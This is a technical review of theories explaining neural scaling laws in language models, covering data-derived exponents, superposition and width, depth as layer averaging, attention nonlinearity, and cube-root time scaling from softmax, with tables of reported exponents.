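Architecture influences the exponent a little in this theory. A nonlinear layer extends the power law to more directions, which lets a bigger model keep improving, but a ReLU layer also lowered s slightly in the paper's experiment. The paper conjectures that better architectures are those that preserve the spectrum.

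Kernel methods, which make predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, lead to a similar conclusion. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan's 2020 theory, as Michaud and colleagues describe it, splits the error into a sum over eigenmodes, which are analogous to the directions above. The theory applies to very wide networks whose internal features barely change in training. Later models from the same group let features adapt, and the exponent then depends on more than the data. Liu and Gore note that in several of these linear models the exponent also depends on the number of layers. Lavie and colleagues add that exponents can depend on whether a network learns features and on how developers pre-process the data.

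The refitted Chinchilla values match the spectral theory's prediction that a and b are equal better than they match the skill theory's formula. This is only weak support for the spectral theory, because Liu and Gore's account also predicts equal exponents. A decisive test would be to predict the exponents' shared value from measurements of text. The spectral theory models linear regression with squared error, which is very different from a transformer trained to predict tokens.

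### An exponent computed from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (February 2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues predicted the data exponent. Their theory is about how much of the preceding text a model can learn to use.

Consider pairs of tokens that stand n positions apart. Some pairs occur together more often than chance would suggest, and this correlation weakens with distance, roughly as n^(−β). A model has to detect it in a finite sample of D tokens, where random variation in the counts is about D^(−1/2). The correlation at distance n stands out from this noise only if n^(−β) is larger than D^(−1/2). Solving for n gives the longest usable context:

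n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

More context makes the next token easier to predict. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its limit as n^(−γ). That limit plays the part of L0. If the model makes good use of everything within its usable context, the reducible loss is whatever entropy a longer context would still remove. Substituting n* for n gives

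L − L0 ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

so b = γ/(2β), with both quantities measured on the text. Cagnetta and colleagues did so for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They got β by counting pairs of tokens. Counting can't give γ, because almost every long context is unique, so they trained models on increasing amounts of text and measured the loss at each context length. These losses are upper bounds on the entropy, and at short contexts they settled down as D grew. Several transformer designs, a non-transformer network called Mamba and a method that looks up matching passages in the corpus gave consistent curves, which is good evidence that γ belongs to the text.

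| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Growth in usable context from ten times the data | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Predicted data exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Where the observed exponent agrees | up to the first 10 of 12 data sizes | all 8 data sizes |

Cagnetta and colleagues measured the exponents by training GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch and fitting slopes to the lowest loss at each data size. The confidence intervals of these slopes overlapped the predictions over the ranges in the last row. No other theory in this section predicts an exponent for language this closely without fitting anything to the learning curve.

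Cagnetta and colleagues also tested the mechanism in two ways. Each context length n has its own learning curve, the loss plotted against D. When they divided D by n^(2β) and multiplied the loss by n^γ, the curves for all context lengths fell onto a single line, as the theory requires. For the LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, though, the curves lined up better with β between 0.6 and 0.7, below the measured value, and they didn't explain why. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, they also checked that the loss from using the available context badly shrinks faster than the total loss, since it would otherwise set the exponent.

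In these small tests, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, even with the most data. Large commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can read contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. On WikiText, correlations fall off in two stages, and β describes only the first, up to about 32 tokens. The theory therefore implies that the exponent would change once the usable context grew past that point.

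The predicted exponents are also only about half the data exponent of 0.28 to 0.37 in the Chinchilla fits. With an exponent of 0.185, halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times the data, compared with 8 times for an exponent of 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that the lower values describe early training and the higher ones late training. The treatment of the floor may also matter, because the rescaling that lines up the curves multiplies the whole loss by n^γ without first subtracting a floor, the same omission that lowered Kaplan's exponents. The predicted and observed values are comparable with each other and agree, but they may not be comparable with Chinchilla's.

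### Data for the exponent, architecture for the coefficient

These theories suggest that the data fix the exponent and that the choice among sufficiently flexible architectures changes only the coefficient. Cagnetta and colleagues lean towards this view, proposing that a broad class of deep architectures has the same exponents on a given dataset but different multiplying constants, for which their theory has no formula.

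Liu and Gore agree that a new architecture would not change the exponent, but they think new data would not change it either. If the data do set the exponent, a developer choosing training text would want to know how quickly a model improves on each kind of text as the model grows, as well as which kind gives the lower loss today.

There is strong evidence that data can change an exponent when the kinds of data are as different as Hestness and colleagues' words and images, though those tasks also used different measures of error. Within language the evidence is weak. Cagnetta and colleagues' predicted exponents for stories and for encyclopedia articles differ by 0.044, with a combined uncertainty of 0.028. The entropy exponents clearly differ, but the large error in β makes the predictions hard to compare.

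The claim about architecture has exceptions. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and kernel methods to have much worse exponents, because these models can't learn quickly from long contexts. But convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, can learn artificial languages built from nested rules with less data than the theory's threshold allows. Cagnetta and colleagues doubt that this carries over to natural text, but they think it suggests that an architecture with a larger exponent may exist.

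### Power laws from data that have none

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) tested the assumption shared by all these theories. They generated sequences by random walks on a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, and trained small transformers to predict the next node. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, each pair of nodes is linked with the same probability, so most nodes have similar numbers of links. Neither the node frequencies nor the graph's spectrum contains a power law.

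The loss fell as a power law even on a graph of about 8,000 nodes with no power law built into its links. The parameter exponent averaged 1.03 and the data exponent 0.75. Exponential fits had about 7 times the squared error for parameters and 24 times for data. Graphs with a power law built into their links gave similar results. The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data do not. Barkeshli and colleagues also point out a problem for the manifold theory, which is that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold.

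But the exponents themselves did depend on the data. Barkeshli and colleagues repeated the experiment with sequences increasingly like real text, using transformers of two layers throughout:

| Training sequences | Parameter exponent a | Data exponent b |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random walks, 8,000 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from a model that knows only which token follows which | 0.98 | 0.55 |
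| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Enlarging the random graph alone raised the parameter exponent by half. In this table, nearly all of the decline in the exponent as text becomes more complex happens in one step, from the simplest text model to the one-layer transformer, although Barkeshli and colleagues describe the decline as steady. The last three values differ by much less than their spread of about 0.1. That pattern would fit a weaker version of universality, in which exponents vary among toy problems but are roughly the same for anything that resembles language.

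Counting transitions would give a data exponent of 1 on any of these graphs, so the transformers learned the random walks less efficiently than a lookup table would. The exponents also depend on the training method. The runs in the table used maximal update parameterisation, a set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. With standard rules, a longer context and larger batches, the parameter exponent on the same web text was 0.35 instead of 0.50. Several settings changed at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, and Barkeshli and colleagues call their evidence for an advantage from maximal update parameterisation preliminary.

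They also warn that small models often fall short because training fails to find a good solution, even when the network could represent one. With perfectly tuned training at every model size, the power law in N might disappear. The random-walk results needed a careful search over learning rates, while the language results were more robust.

A single exponent may not describe even the best-known data. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the recovered Chinchilla losses separately for each model size and found data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, averaging 0.41. Their fit was considerably better than the usual formula, which has one exponent for all sizes, but it also had many more adjustable constants. Michaud and colleagues had fitted the Pythia models' losses without a floor, and adding one nearly doubled the parameter exponent.

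None of this explains where the power law comes from when the data don't follow one. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a power law might develop in the network's internal activations during training, which would allow a modified form of the spectral theory to still hold. Liu and Gore also look for the source inside the network, in the overlap between features when a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

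## 2025 to 2026: why loss falls in inverse proportion to width and depth

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. The length of that vector is the model's width, m, and the number of layers is its depth, ℓ. A standard transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so a wide, shallow model can have the same parameter count, N, as a narrow, deep one. Kaplan's law and Chinchilla's law both measure model size by N alone. In two papers, from May 2025 and February 2026, Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and their co-authors gave width and depth separate terms in the loss. They argued that these terms fall as 1/m and 1/ℓ, for reasons that don't involve a power law in the data.

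Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (2026), explains the split with two idealised cases. A model that processed information perfectly would still have what Liu calls a representation loss, because it would store that information in only m numbers. A model that stored information perfectly would still have a transformation loss, because it would have only ℓ steps to turn the input into a prediction.

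### Packing features into too few dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a particular word or topic. Researchers who study the internals of language models commonly assume that each feature has its own direction in the m-dimensional space, and that a token's vector is roughly the sum of the directions of its active features. Only m directions can all be perpendicular to one another. A model with a width of a few thousand has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and probably many more abstract concepts, so its feature directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

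*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured how superposition affects the loss in a toy model adapted from one that Anthropic published in 2022. The input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is active with probability p_i, in which case it has a random strength between 0 and 2. Otherwise it is zero. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, and the same matrix expands them back into n. A bias and a ReLU then remove small errors. The loss is the squared difference between the output and the input. The model doesn't predict tokens and has no layers, so all the loss comes from storing n features in m dimensions.

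Each feature's vector is a row of W. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, which makes the model drop the rarer features. With enough weight decay, the model stores only about the m most frequent features, with almost no overlap. Liu and colleagues also reversed the weight decay, pushing every row towards a length of 1, and the model then stored all n features in overlapping directions. This let them vary superposition without changing the data. At a given width, more superposition meant lower loss.

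When superposition is weak, the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. The data then set the exponent, as in the skill and spectral theories. If frequencies fall with rank as i^(−(1+s)), with s above 0, the loss from the features beyond the m-th falls as m^(−s). (Liu and colleagues write α for 1 + s.) The trained models with the least superposition had exponents close to s.

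When superposition is strong, the loss comes from interference. If feature j is active, the output for feature i picks up a false signal proportional to the overlap (the dot product) of the two vectors, and the loss squares it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared overlaps of a unit vector with m perpendicular directions add up to exactly 1, so they average 1/m. Clever packing can't do much better when there are many vectors. For ν unit vectors, the average squared overlap is at least

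(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

which is close to 1/m once ν is much larger than m. With 50,000 vectors, the minimum is 0.00098 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 at a width of 2,000. Doubling the width halves the interference and therefore the loss.

Feature frequencies don't appear in this argument. Liu and colleagues tested it with 10,240 features, widths from 8 to 1,024 and three patterns of frequency. Under strong superposition, the width exponent was 1.01 ± 0.05 when frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they fell as a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. Under weak superposition, only the power-law frequencies gave a power-law loss.

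### Where the data come back in

In m dimensions, at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors can all have the same minimal overlap. In the trained toy models, roughly the m²/2 most frequent features came close to this arrangement, while the rarer ones overlapped much more. If the rarer features dominate the loss, it follows the total frequency of features beyond rank m²/2, which is proportional to (m²)^(−s), or m^(−2s).

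| Superposition and data | Main source of the loss | Width exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, with s above 0 | Features the model drops | s, or α − 1 |
| Strong, with s below about 0.5 | Small overlaps among well-stored features | about 1 |
| Strong, with s above about 0.5 | Large overlaps among rare features | about 2s, or 2(α − 1) |

Liu and colleagues summarise the strong cases as an exponent equal to the larger of 1 and 2s, a rule they call an observation because they did not solve the toy model. The rule is odd because if the loss were a fixed sum of a 1/m part and an m^(−2s) part, the slower-falling part would dominate at large widths and the exponent would be the smaller of the two. Their explanation is that when frequencies fall steeply, training protects the frequent features so well that the rare ones supply most of the remaining loss. They can't predict exactly where the exponent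 switches from 1 to 2s. When they made the models wide enough for every feature to have small overlaps, the exponent still rose above 1 for steep frequencies, though by less than the rule predicts.

The width exponent is therefore universal only within a range of data, and it can also vary with the set-up. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports a width exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01 in a related toy model, for widths from 32 to 512, and describes this as roughly inverse scaling. With that exponent, doubling the width removes 59% of the width-limited loss, compared with 50% for an exponent of 1.

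Real text seems to fall inside the universal range. Liu and colleagues counted tokens in four collections of text and found that frequency falls with rank as a power law with an exponent close to 1, so s is close to 0. Applying this result to the model assumes that tokens are the right things to count as features.

### Width in real models

Liu and colleagues checked whether real models behave like the toy model by examining four open families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. A language model's output layer holds one vector per token, and the model scores each token by how well its vector matches the final hidden vector. These models have far more tokens than dimensions, yet none of the token vectors had shrunk to zero, so the models are in strong superposition, at least for tokens. The average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly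 as 1/m, but the points were too noisy for them to fit a line.

They then measured each model's loss on four datasets and fitted all the results with one width exponent and one coefficient, plus a separate constant for each pairing of family and dataset. The width exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. A second estimate came from Chinchilla, whose parameter count grows as about m^2.52, so a parameter exponent of 0.35 corresponds to a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

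Both numbers are close to 1, but neither isolates the effect of width, because the wider models in all these families are also deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the depth-limited loss shrinks at about the same rate, because developers choose sensible combinations of width and depth. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the measurements support one interpretation of the output layer but don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Many mechanisms could give an exponent near 1, including the one in Bahri and colleagues' variance argument for very wide networks. The overlap measurements are better evidence for superposition than the loss curve is, because they test the mechanism directly.

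### Three accounts of what extra layers do

A transformer layer adds an update to a token's vector instead of replacing the vector. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three accounts of what additional updates achieve.

Under compositional assembly, successive layers build more abstract features, perhaps grammar, then meaning, then reasoning. The loss would then depend on how much of this hierarchy fits in the available layers, and therefore on the data. Under procedural assembly, the layers follow a smooth path from input to output in small steps, as in a computer simulation of an orbit, and extra layers make the steps smaller. Under ensemble averaging, each layer computes a noisy estimate of the same transformation, and the errors partly cancel.

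Liu and colleagues derived a depth exponent for each of the last two accounts. On a smooth path, each of ℓ steps covers 1/ℓ of the distance, and a straight step misses a curved path by about 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, their total is about √ℓ times one error, or ℓ^(−3/2). Loss is quadratic in small errors, so it falls as ℓ^(−3). Under averaging, each layer supplies 1/ℓ of the answer with an independent error of similar size. The total error is about √ℓ/ℓ, or ℓ^(−1/2), so the loss falls as ℓ^(−1).

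Both results depend on the errors being independent. If all the errors pointed the same way, the smooth path would give ℓ^(−2), and averaging would give no improvement.

Liu and colleagues checked the derivations by training small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher. When every layer of the teacher had the same weights, its path was smooth, and fully trained students had a depth exponent close to 3. When the teacher's layers had unrelated random weights, the path was jagged, and the exponent stayed near 1 regardless of the other settings. They then gave the students a more accurate stepping scheme, for which the theory predicts an exponent of 5 on a smooth path. The measured exponent rose to about 4 for the smooth teacher and did not change for the jagged one.

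### What layers do in language models

Liu and colleagues tested which account fits real models by running about 2 million tokens of web text through Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, and measuring the angle by which each layer turned each token's vector. The layers at either end turned it by nearly 90 degrees, while those in between turned it by small, similar angles.

Liu and colleagues found that 99.6% of tokens received roughly even updates throughout the middle layers. The vectors of the other 0.4% stopped moving early, as those of easy tokens would if layers built up abstractions one level at a time, and the ones they checked were the opening tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each layer turned the vectors by a smaller angle on average, in approximately inverse proportion to depth, so extra layers seem to divide the same work into smaller steps. Results were similar in Qwen2.5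 and OPT models, though the two groups of tokens were harder to tell apart in OPT.

This is strong evidence against the idea that each new layer handles a new level of abstraction. But the same data fit a weaker form of composition, in which layers form groups with different jobs and average their errors within each group. A deeper model would then have bigger groups. Liu and colleagues found two such groups in Pythia-12b when it completed a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle". An earlier group recalled facts about the building, and a later one picked out the city. This result covers only one sentence in one model, because the smaller Pythia models rarely got the answer right.

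The evidence separating averaging from a smooth path is weaker. On a smooth path, neighbouring layers should push a vector in similar directions. In Pythia, the angle between successive updates was large, which suggests the updates are nearly unrelated. But a large angle doesn't rule out a smooth path, because the students of the smooth teacher also had angles far from zero, though smaller than those of the jagged teacher's students.

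The exponent alone isn't enough to decide the question either. Students trained on the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 when their targets were peaked distributions and training had not converged. Language models learn peaked distributions too, and their training stops while the loss is still falling. Liu and colleagues excluded this case because they wanted the exponent for a fully trained model.

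### Fitting width, depth and data together

Liu and colleagues then split Chinchilla's parameter term into a width term and a depth term:

L = L0 + c_m/m^(a_m) + c_ℓ/ℓ^(a_ℓ) + c_D/D^b

Simply adding the terms is a proposal, supported by how well the formula fits. In an overview, Liu calls the formula semi-empirical and expects terms that mix width and depth to matter in small models.

Liu and colleagues dropped the 40 runs with the highest loss from the recovered Chinchilla data and fitted all seven numbers to the remaining 203. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data, and the formula missed the observed losses by 0.4% on average. Because the first and last layers behave differently from the rest, they also tried counting only ℓ − 2 layers, which changed the depth exponent to 1.1 ± 0.2.

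The width result is good evidence for an exponent near 1. The depth result easily excludes 3, the exponent expected for a fully trained smooth path, but it is also compatible with 0.7 or 1.6. The Chinchilla models grew in width and depth together, so it is hard to tell from the data which of the two reduced the loss. Liu and colleagues also refitted random resamples of the same 203 runs and got a depth exponent of 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02, one-fifteenth of the standard error of the main fit. The two measures of uncertainty seem incompatible. The optimizer may have stopped before reaching the best fit, as happened in Hoffmann and colleagues' original analysis.

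If both exponents are 1, the best shape for a given N keeps width and depth in a fixed proportion, and both terms then fall as N^(−1/3). This exponent of 1/3 is close to the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.348, and that agreement is the main reason to take the two laws seriously as an explanation of how loss scales with N.

It also predicts that the best depth should grow as N^(1/3). Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained models of 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters, and found that the best depth grew as N^0.46. At that rate, a model with ten times the parameters should have 2.9 times as many layers, rather than the predicted 2.2 times. If the loss is still a sum of two power laws, one in width and one in depth, this result implies that the depth exponent is only about 0.6 times the width exponent.

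These models were tiny and may be too small for the laws to apply. They also read text byte by byte, and the number of attention heads changed with the width. But their shape varied at a fixed parameter count, which the Chinchilla runs did not do systematically.

*Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) tests much deeper models, raising the depth from 8 to 128 layers with the width fixed at 512 and the training data at 30 billion tokens. With depth on a logarithmic axis, a standard transformer's loss departed from its trend at the last doubling. Under a 1/ℓ law, each doubling should bring half the gain of the one before, so the curve should flatten from the start. A modified design, which limits how updates accumulate in the token's vector, kept more of its gain per doubling and stayed closer to a straight line. At 128 layers these models are very narrow for their depth, so terms that mix width and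 depth could be large.

### Attention as a reason for averaging

Liu and colleagues' depth paper leaves open why layers would behave like an ensemble. In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (October 2026), Peng, Liu, Gore and colleagues look for the answer in attention, the part of a transformer layer that scores earlier tokens for relevance and takes a weighted sum of the information they carry. In most language models, a function called a softmax converts the scores into probabilities, which serve as the weights. This makes attention nonlinear and lets it concentrate on a few tokens. Theorists often drop the softmax and use the raw scores as weights because this linear attention is easier to solve.

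Peng and colleagues gave small attention-only models a context of example vectors with numerical labels, and a new vector to label. The right answer was the label of the matching example in the easy task and the average label of the two most similar examples in the difficult one. They varied how quickly the variance of the inputs, and of the rule that produced the labels, fell off from one direction to the next. In the spectral theory, decay rates like these set the exponent.

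On the easy task, linear attention improved with depth as a power law, with an exponent from about 1.1 to 3.3 depending on the spectrum. It learned strong directions in the first few layers and weak ones much later. Nonlinear attention solved the same task in one layer by putting almost all its weight on the matching example.

The pattern reversed on the difficult task, where linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers, at a high loss. Nonlinear attention kept improving, with an exponent close to 1 for every spectrum tested, and it learned strong and weak directions at the same rate. A one-layer model chose the right examples slightly better than a 256-layer model in its easiest contexts but failed badly in the hardest ones, where the 256-layer model was much more reliable. The extra layers seem to have helped because a single rule for choosing examples can't suit every context,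 and the mistakes of many rules partly cancel.

These experiments give a plausible reason for layers to act as an ensemble, and show that a depth exponent that depends on the data under linear attention can become nearly fixed under softmax. But when the target was the average of sixteen examples instead of two, the exponent fell to between 0.79 and 0.88. Peng and colleagues suggest that the law may hold only at greater depth when the target is less peaked. When they let the context examples influence one another, as in a real transformer, the two-example task still showed roughly inverse scaling, but extra layers no longer helped on the sixteen-example task. They say the mechanism need not be universal or dominant in language models.

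### What sets the two coefficients

The theories are less informative about the coefficients than about the exponents. Most of the formulas come from toy models, and the claims about language models are mainly expectations. In the table, E is the average number of features active at once, σ² is the variance of their strengths, and R is the length of a token's vector in the output layer.

| Coefficient | Prediction | Basis |
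|---|---|---|
| Width, toy model with 1 to about 7 active features | Proportional to E | Measured |
| Width, toy model with many active features | 2σ²E² · ln(n/E) | Derived with an approximation, and trained toy models agree |
| Width, output layer of a language model | About nR²e^(−R)/2, with n the vocabulary size | Follows from an idealised calculation, not tested |
| Depth, attention toy model | Disagreement between layers, minus a correction | Exact split of the loss, with sizes measured |
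| Depth, language model | Depends on what a single layer can express | Expected |

Liu and colleagues' width paper found that the loss is roughly proportional to E and that E does not affect the exponent. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, analysed the case of many active features and found that the coefficient grows approximately as the square of E, with a logarithmic correction. Each active feature receives interference from all the others, so both the number of affected features and the noise on each grow with E. The logarithm arises because the bias has to be large enough to silence the many inactive features. With 10,000 features, raising E from 50 to 100 multiplies the coefficient by about 3.5. The linear result may describe only the range the earlier experiments covered, in which few features were active together.

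Guo and colleagues also found that the 1/m law holds only above a minimum width, which grows as E · ln(n/E). Below it, the model does not represent some features, and the loss barely changes with width. Uneven feature frequencies raise this minimum width and lower the loss. This is the best support so far for Liu and Gore's expectation that feature frequencies affect the width coefficient. Nobody can yet calculate the effect for real text, because the formula requires both n and E, and Liu writes that the number of features a language model needs can't be estimated.

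The output-layer formula depends only on measurable quantities. Liu and colleagues expanded the cross-entropy for an idealised model whose final vector points exactly along the correct token's vector. The part that depends on width is proportional to the squared overlaps, so they expect 1/m to hold for cross-entropy as well as squared error. If all token vectors have length R, the same expansion gives the coefficient in the table. Longer vectors should lower this coefficient sharply, because they make the wrong tokens much less probable. But many contexts have several reasonable continuations, and the model has to spread its probability among them, which limits how long the vectors can usefully be. The coefficient should therefore depend on how predictable the text is, a property of the data unrelated to feature frequencies.

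One result from real models is less encouraging for research on the width coefficient. Liu and colleagues fitted the four open model families with a single coefficient, despite their different training data and designs, and the loss lines had similar slopes when plotted against 1/m. The coefficient may hardly vary in practice, or the differences may be too small to see while depth also varies.

For depth, the clearest formula comes from Peng and colleagues' attention model, in which the output is the average of the ℓ layers' separate predictions. The loss then splits exactly into

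loss = S + V/ℓ

where S is the error that layers have in common, averaged over pairs of layers, and V is half the average squared difference between the predictions of two layers. Peng and colleagues point out that this split does not prove the inverse-depth law, because S and V could themselves change with depth. Their experiments showed both settling to constants that depend on the data. S approached its limit from below, at a rate of about 1/ℓ, so the coefficient of 1/ℓ in the total loss is V minus a correction.

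The same formula shows that a lower depth coefficient isn't always an improvement. The average error of a single layer is S + V. If a new design makes the layers agree more without making any of them more accurate, V falls and S rises by the same amount, so the depth coefficient shrinks but the total loss goes up. In a fit like Liu and colleagues', an error shared by all of a language model's layers would look like part of L0 or of the width term. Comparing depth coefficients across designs therefore requires comparing the other fitted numbers too.

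Making each layer more accurate would avoid this trade-off. Liu and Gore expect activation functions, position embeddings (which tell the model where each token is) and normalisation to change the depth coefficient, because they change what a single layer can express. Their expectation follows from the averaging picture, but they give no formula linking these choices to the coefficient.

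## 2026: why loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time

Width and depth limit how low a model's loss could fall with unlimited training. The rest of the reducible loss remains because training stops. When the exponents for parameters and data are equal, this part is half the reducible loss of a compute-optimal model. In February 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues argued in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that it falls as the inverse cube root of training time. They attribute the slow decline to the softmax in a model's output layer.

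Training time here means the dynamic time, τ, the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. A step at half the learning rate moves the parameters about half as far, so it counts for half as much.

### Confidence needs widely spread logits

A language model's output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so only the differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely, and one whose logit is 5 higher is 148 times as likely. A model therefore needs widely spread logits to produce a peaked distribution, which puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

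Liu and colleagues isolated this problem in a toy model with a teacher and a student. Each is a single matrix that turns 32 random numbers into 128 logits, followed by a softmax. The teacher's matrix is fixed, and the student's starts at zero and is trained to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Here s is the standard deviation of the student's logits (in the previous two sections it described the data), and s* is the standard deviation of the teacher's. A large s* makes the teacher's probabilities peaked.

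In training, the student's matrix soon pointed in nearly the same direction as the teacher's and then mostly grew. Liu and colleagues therefore assumed the two matrices are exactly proportional, which leaves only s to solve for. Such a student always ranks the classes correctly, and its only error is underconfidence.

For most inputs, the top class has a clear lead, and a student with a large s gives it nearly all the probability. The remaining loss comes from near-ties. Let g be the gap between the teacher's top two logits, measured in units of the spread, so that the student's own gap is s·g. With g = 0.1 and s = 10, the student gives the runner-up 27% of the probability, when a very confident teacher would give it almost none. At s = 50 the runner-up gets 0.7%. Only inputs with g below roughly 1/s still cost much, and their share of all inputs is about ρ/s, where ρ is the probability density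 of g at zero. So

L ≈ k/s  and  −dL/ds ≈ k/s²

where k is proportional to ρ. The approximation needs s to be well above √(2 ln n), for n output classes, and well below s*.

Doubling s halves the loss but leaves only a quarter of the gradient to drive the next increase. Liu and colleagues treat training as gradient flow, the smooth limit of many small steps down the gradient, and find

ds/dτ = (e/n) · k/s²

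Here e is the optimizer's effective step factor, not the base of natural logarithms. It is 1 for plain gradient descent and unknown for Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, which rescales each parameter's update. Integrating gives s³ ≈ 3ekτ/n, so s grows as τ^(1/3) and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3). Increasing dynamic time tenfold removes 54% of this part of the loss, and halving this part takes eight times the dynamic time.

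### What the coefficient depends on

Liu and colleagues stop at the exponent, but their equations also determine the coefficient. Putting the solution for s back into L ≈ k/s gives

L ≈ k^(2/3) · (n/(3e))^(1/3) · τ^(−1/3)

Rearranging the formula gives nk²/(3eL³) as the dynamic time needed to bring this part of the loss down to L. Halving k would lower the coefficient by only 37% but cut the time to a quarter, and doubling e would halve the time.

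The constant k measures how common near-ties are. If each near-tie involves only two classes, k = (π²/12)·ρ, or about 0.82ρ. Liu and colleagues illustrate a near-tie with the phrase "my favorite pet is a", which "dog" and "cat" might complete almost equally often. Exact ties add nothing to k, because a student of any confidence splits the probability evenly between the tied classes. For independent Gaussian logits, ρ is about √(2 ln n), which makes k about 2.6 for 128 classes and 3.7 for 32,000. Nobody has a comparable formula for text. Liu and Gore say that the coefficient depends on the statistics of the output distribution but that the precise mechanism is unclear.

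Liu and colleagues tested whether power laws in the data could change the exponent, as the theories of 2020 to 2026 would suggest. They gave the teacher's matrix a power-law spectrum, with powers from 0 to 2, and the exponent of the loss stayed at 1/3. A power-law spectrum in the inputs seemed to change only the coefficient. They then removed the softmax and trained on the squared error between logits, and the exponent now depended on the data. The loss fell exponentially when all input directions had equal variance, and as a power law close to τ^(−1/2) when the variances fell as the inverse square of their rank. The spectral theories and the cube-root law may both be right about the systems they describe, which differ in whether the loss depends on the weights through a strongly nonlinear softmax.

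The toy model does not match the predicted exponents exactly. In a direct calculation with s* = 100, the loss fell as s^(−1.15) and the gradient as s^(−2.26), where the theory predicts −1 and −2. Together these imply a time exponent of 0.35. In the best training run with Adam, s grew as τ^0.38. The exponent can therefore be off by a few hundredths even in a system built to satisfy the assumptions. Published data exponents for language models differ from 1/3 by about the same amount.

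### A derivation that includes noise and misalignment

The February theory cannot describe how a model's error rate falls, because its student always ranks the classes correctly and so never makes a mistake. It also leaves out gradient noise, the random variation from estimating each update on a limited batch. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) covers both the error rate and gradient noise for a similar one-layer student. Its teacher gives hard labels, which name a single correct class with certainty, and the student sees each example only once.

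They split the student's logits into a part that follows the teacher and a random remainder. The first part grows without limit, while gradient noise keeps the second from vanishing, so it settles at a constant level when the learning rate is fixed. They proved that, in the limit of very many inputs, only examples close to the boundary between two classes keep driving learning. These examples form an active layer that gets thinner as the student's predictions become more confident, and the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time.

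With the noise set to zero, their growth equation is the same as Liu and colleagues', including the value of k, except that n − 1 replaces n. This agreement supports the coefficient as well as the exponent, at least for this kind of network. Noise raises the coefficient of the loss but doesn't change its exponent.

At a fixed learning rate, the error rate also falls as the inverse cube root of time, but only because of gradient noise. Without noise, it would fall faster than any power law. If the learning rate instead decays as the inverse square root of the number of steps, the error exponent, measured in steps, improves from 0.33 to 0.42, while the loss exponent worsens to 0.17. The loss exponent is still 1/3 when measured in τ, because τ grows more slowly as the learning rate decays. This gives some support for using τ as the natural measure of training time for loss. But learning-rate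 decay did lower the loss of Porian and colleagues' transformers, so gradient noise probably matters more for a real model's loss than it does in this toy model.

### Evidence from language models

The mechanism requires the distribution of the next token to be peaked. Liu and colleagues took Hoffmann and colleagues' loss floor of 1.69 nats as an upper limit on the distribution's average entropy. They calculated that n = 32,000 independent Gaussian logits would need a standard deviation of 6.87 to give that entropy, which is above the threshold √(2 ln n) of 4.55.

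Language passes the threshold in this test, but not by much. The cube-root law needs s to be well above 4.55 and well below s*. Liu and colleagues' fuller formula for the loss reduces to k(s* − s)²/(s·s*²), which is only 11% of k/s when s = 4.55 and s* = 6.87. In a Gaussian toy model with these numbers, the law would hold over almost no range. It could still hold over some range in real text, because 6.87 is a minimum for s* and an average hides contexts that are far more predictable than others. But the output layer seems less likely to be the cause than the comparison of 6.87 with 4.55 suggests.

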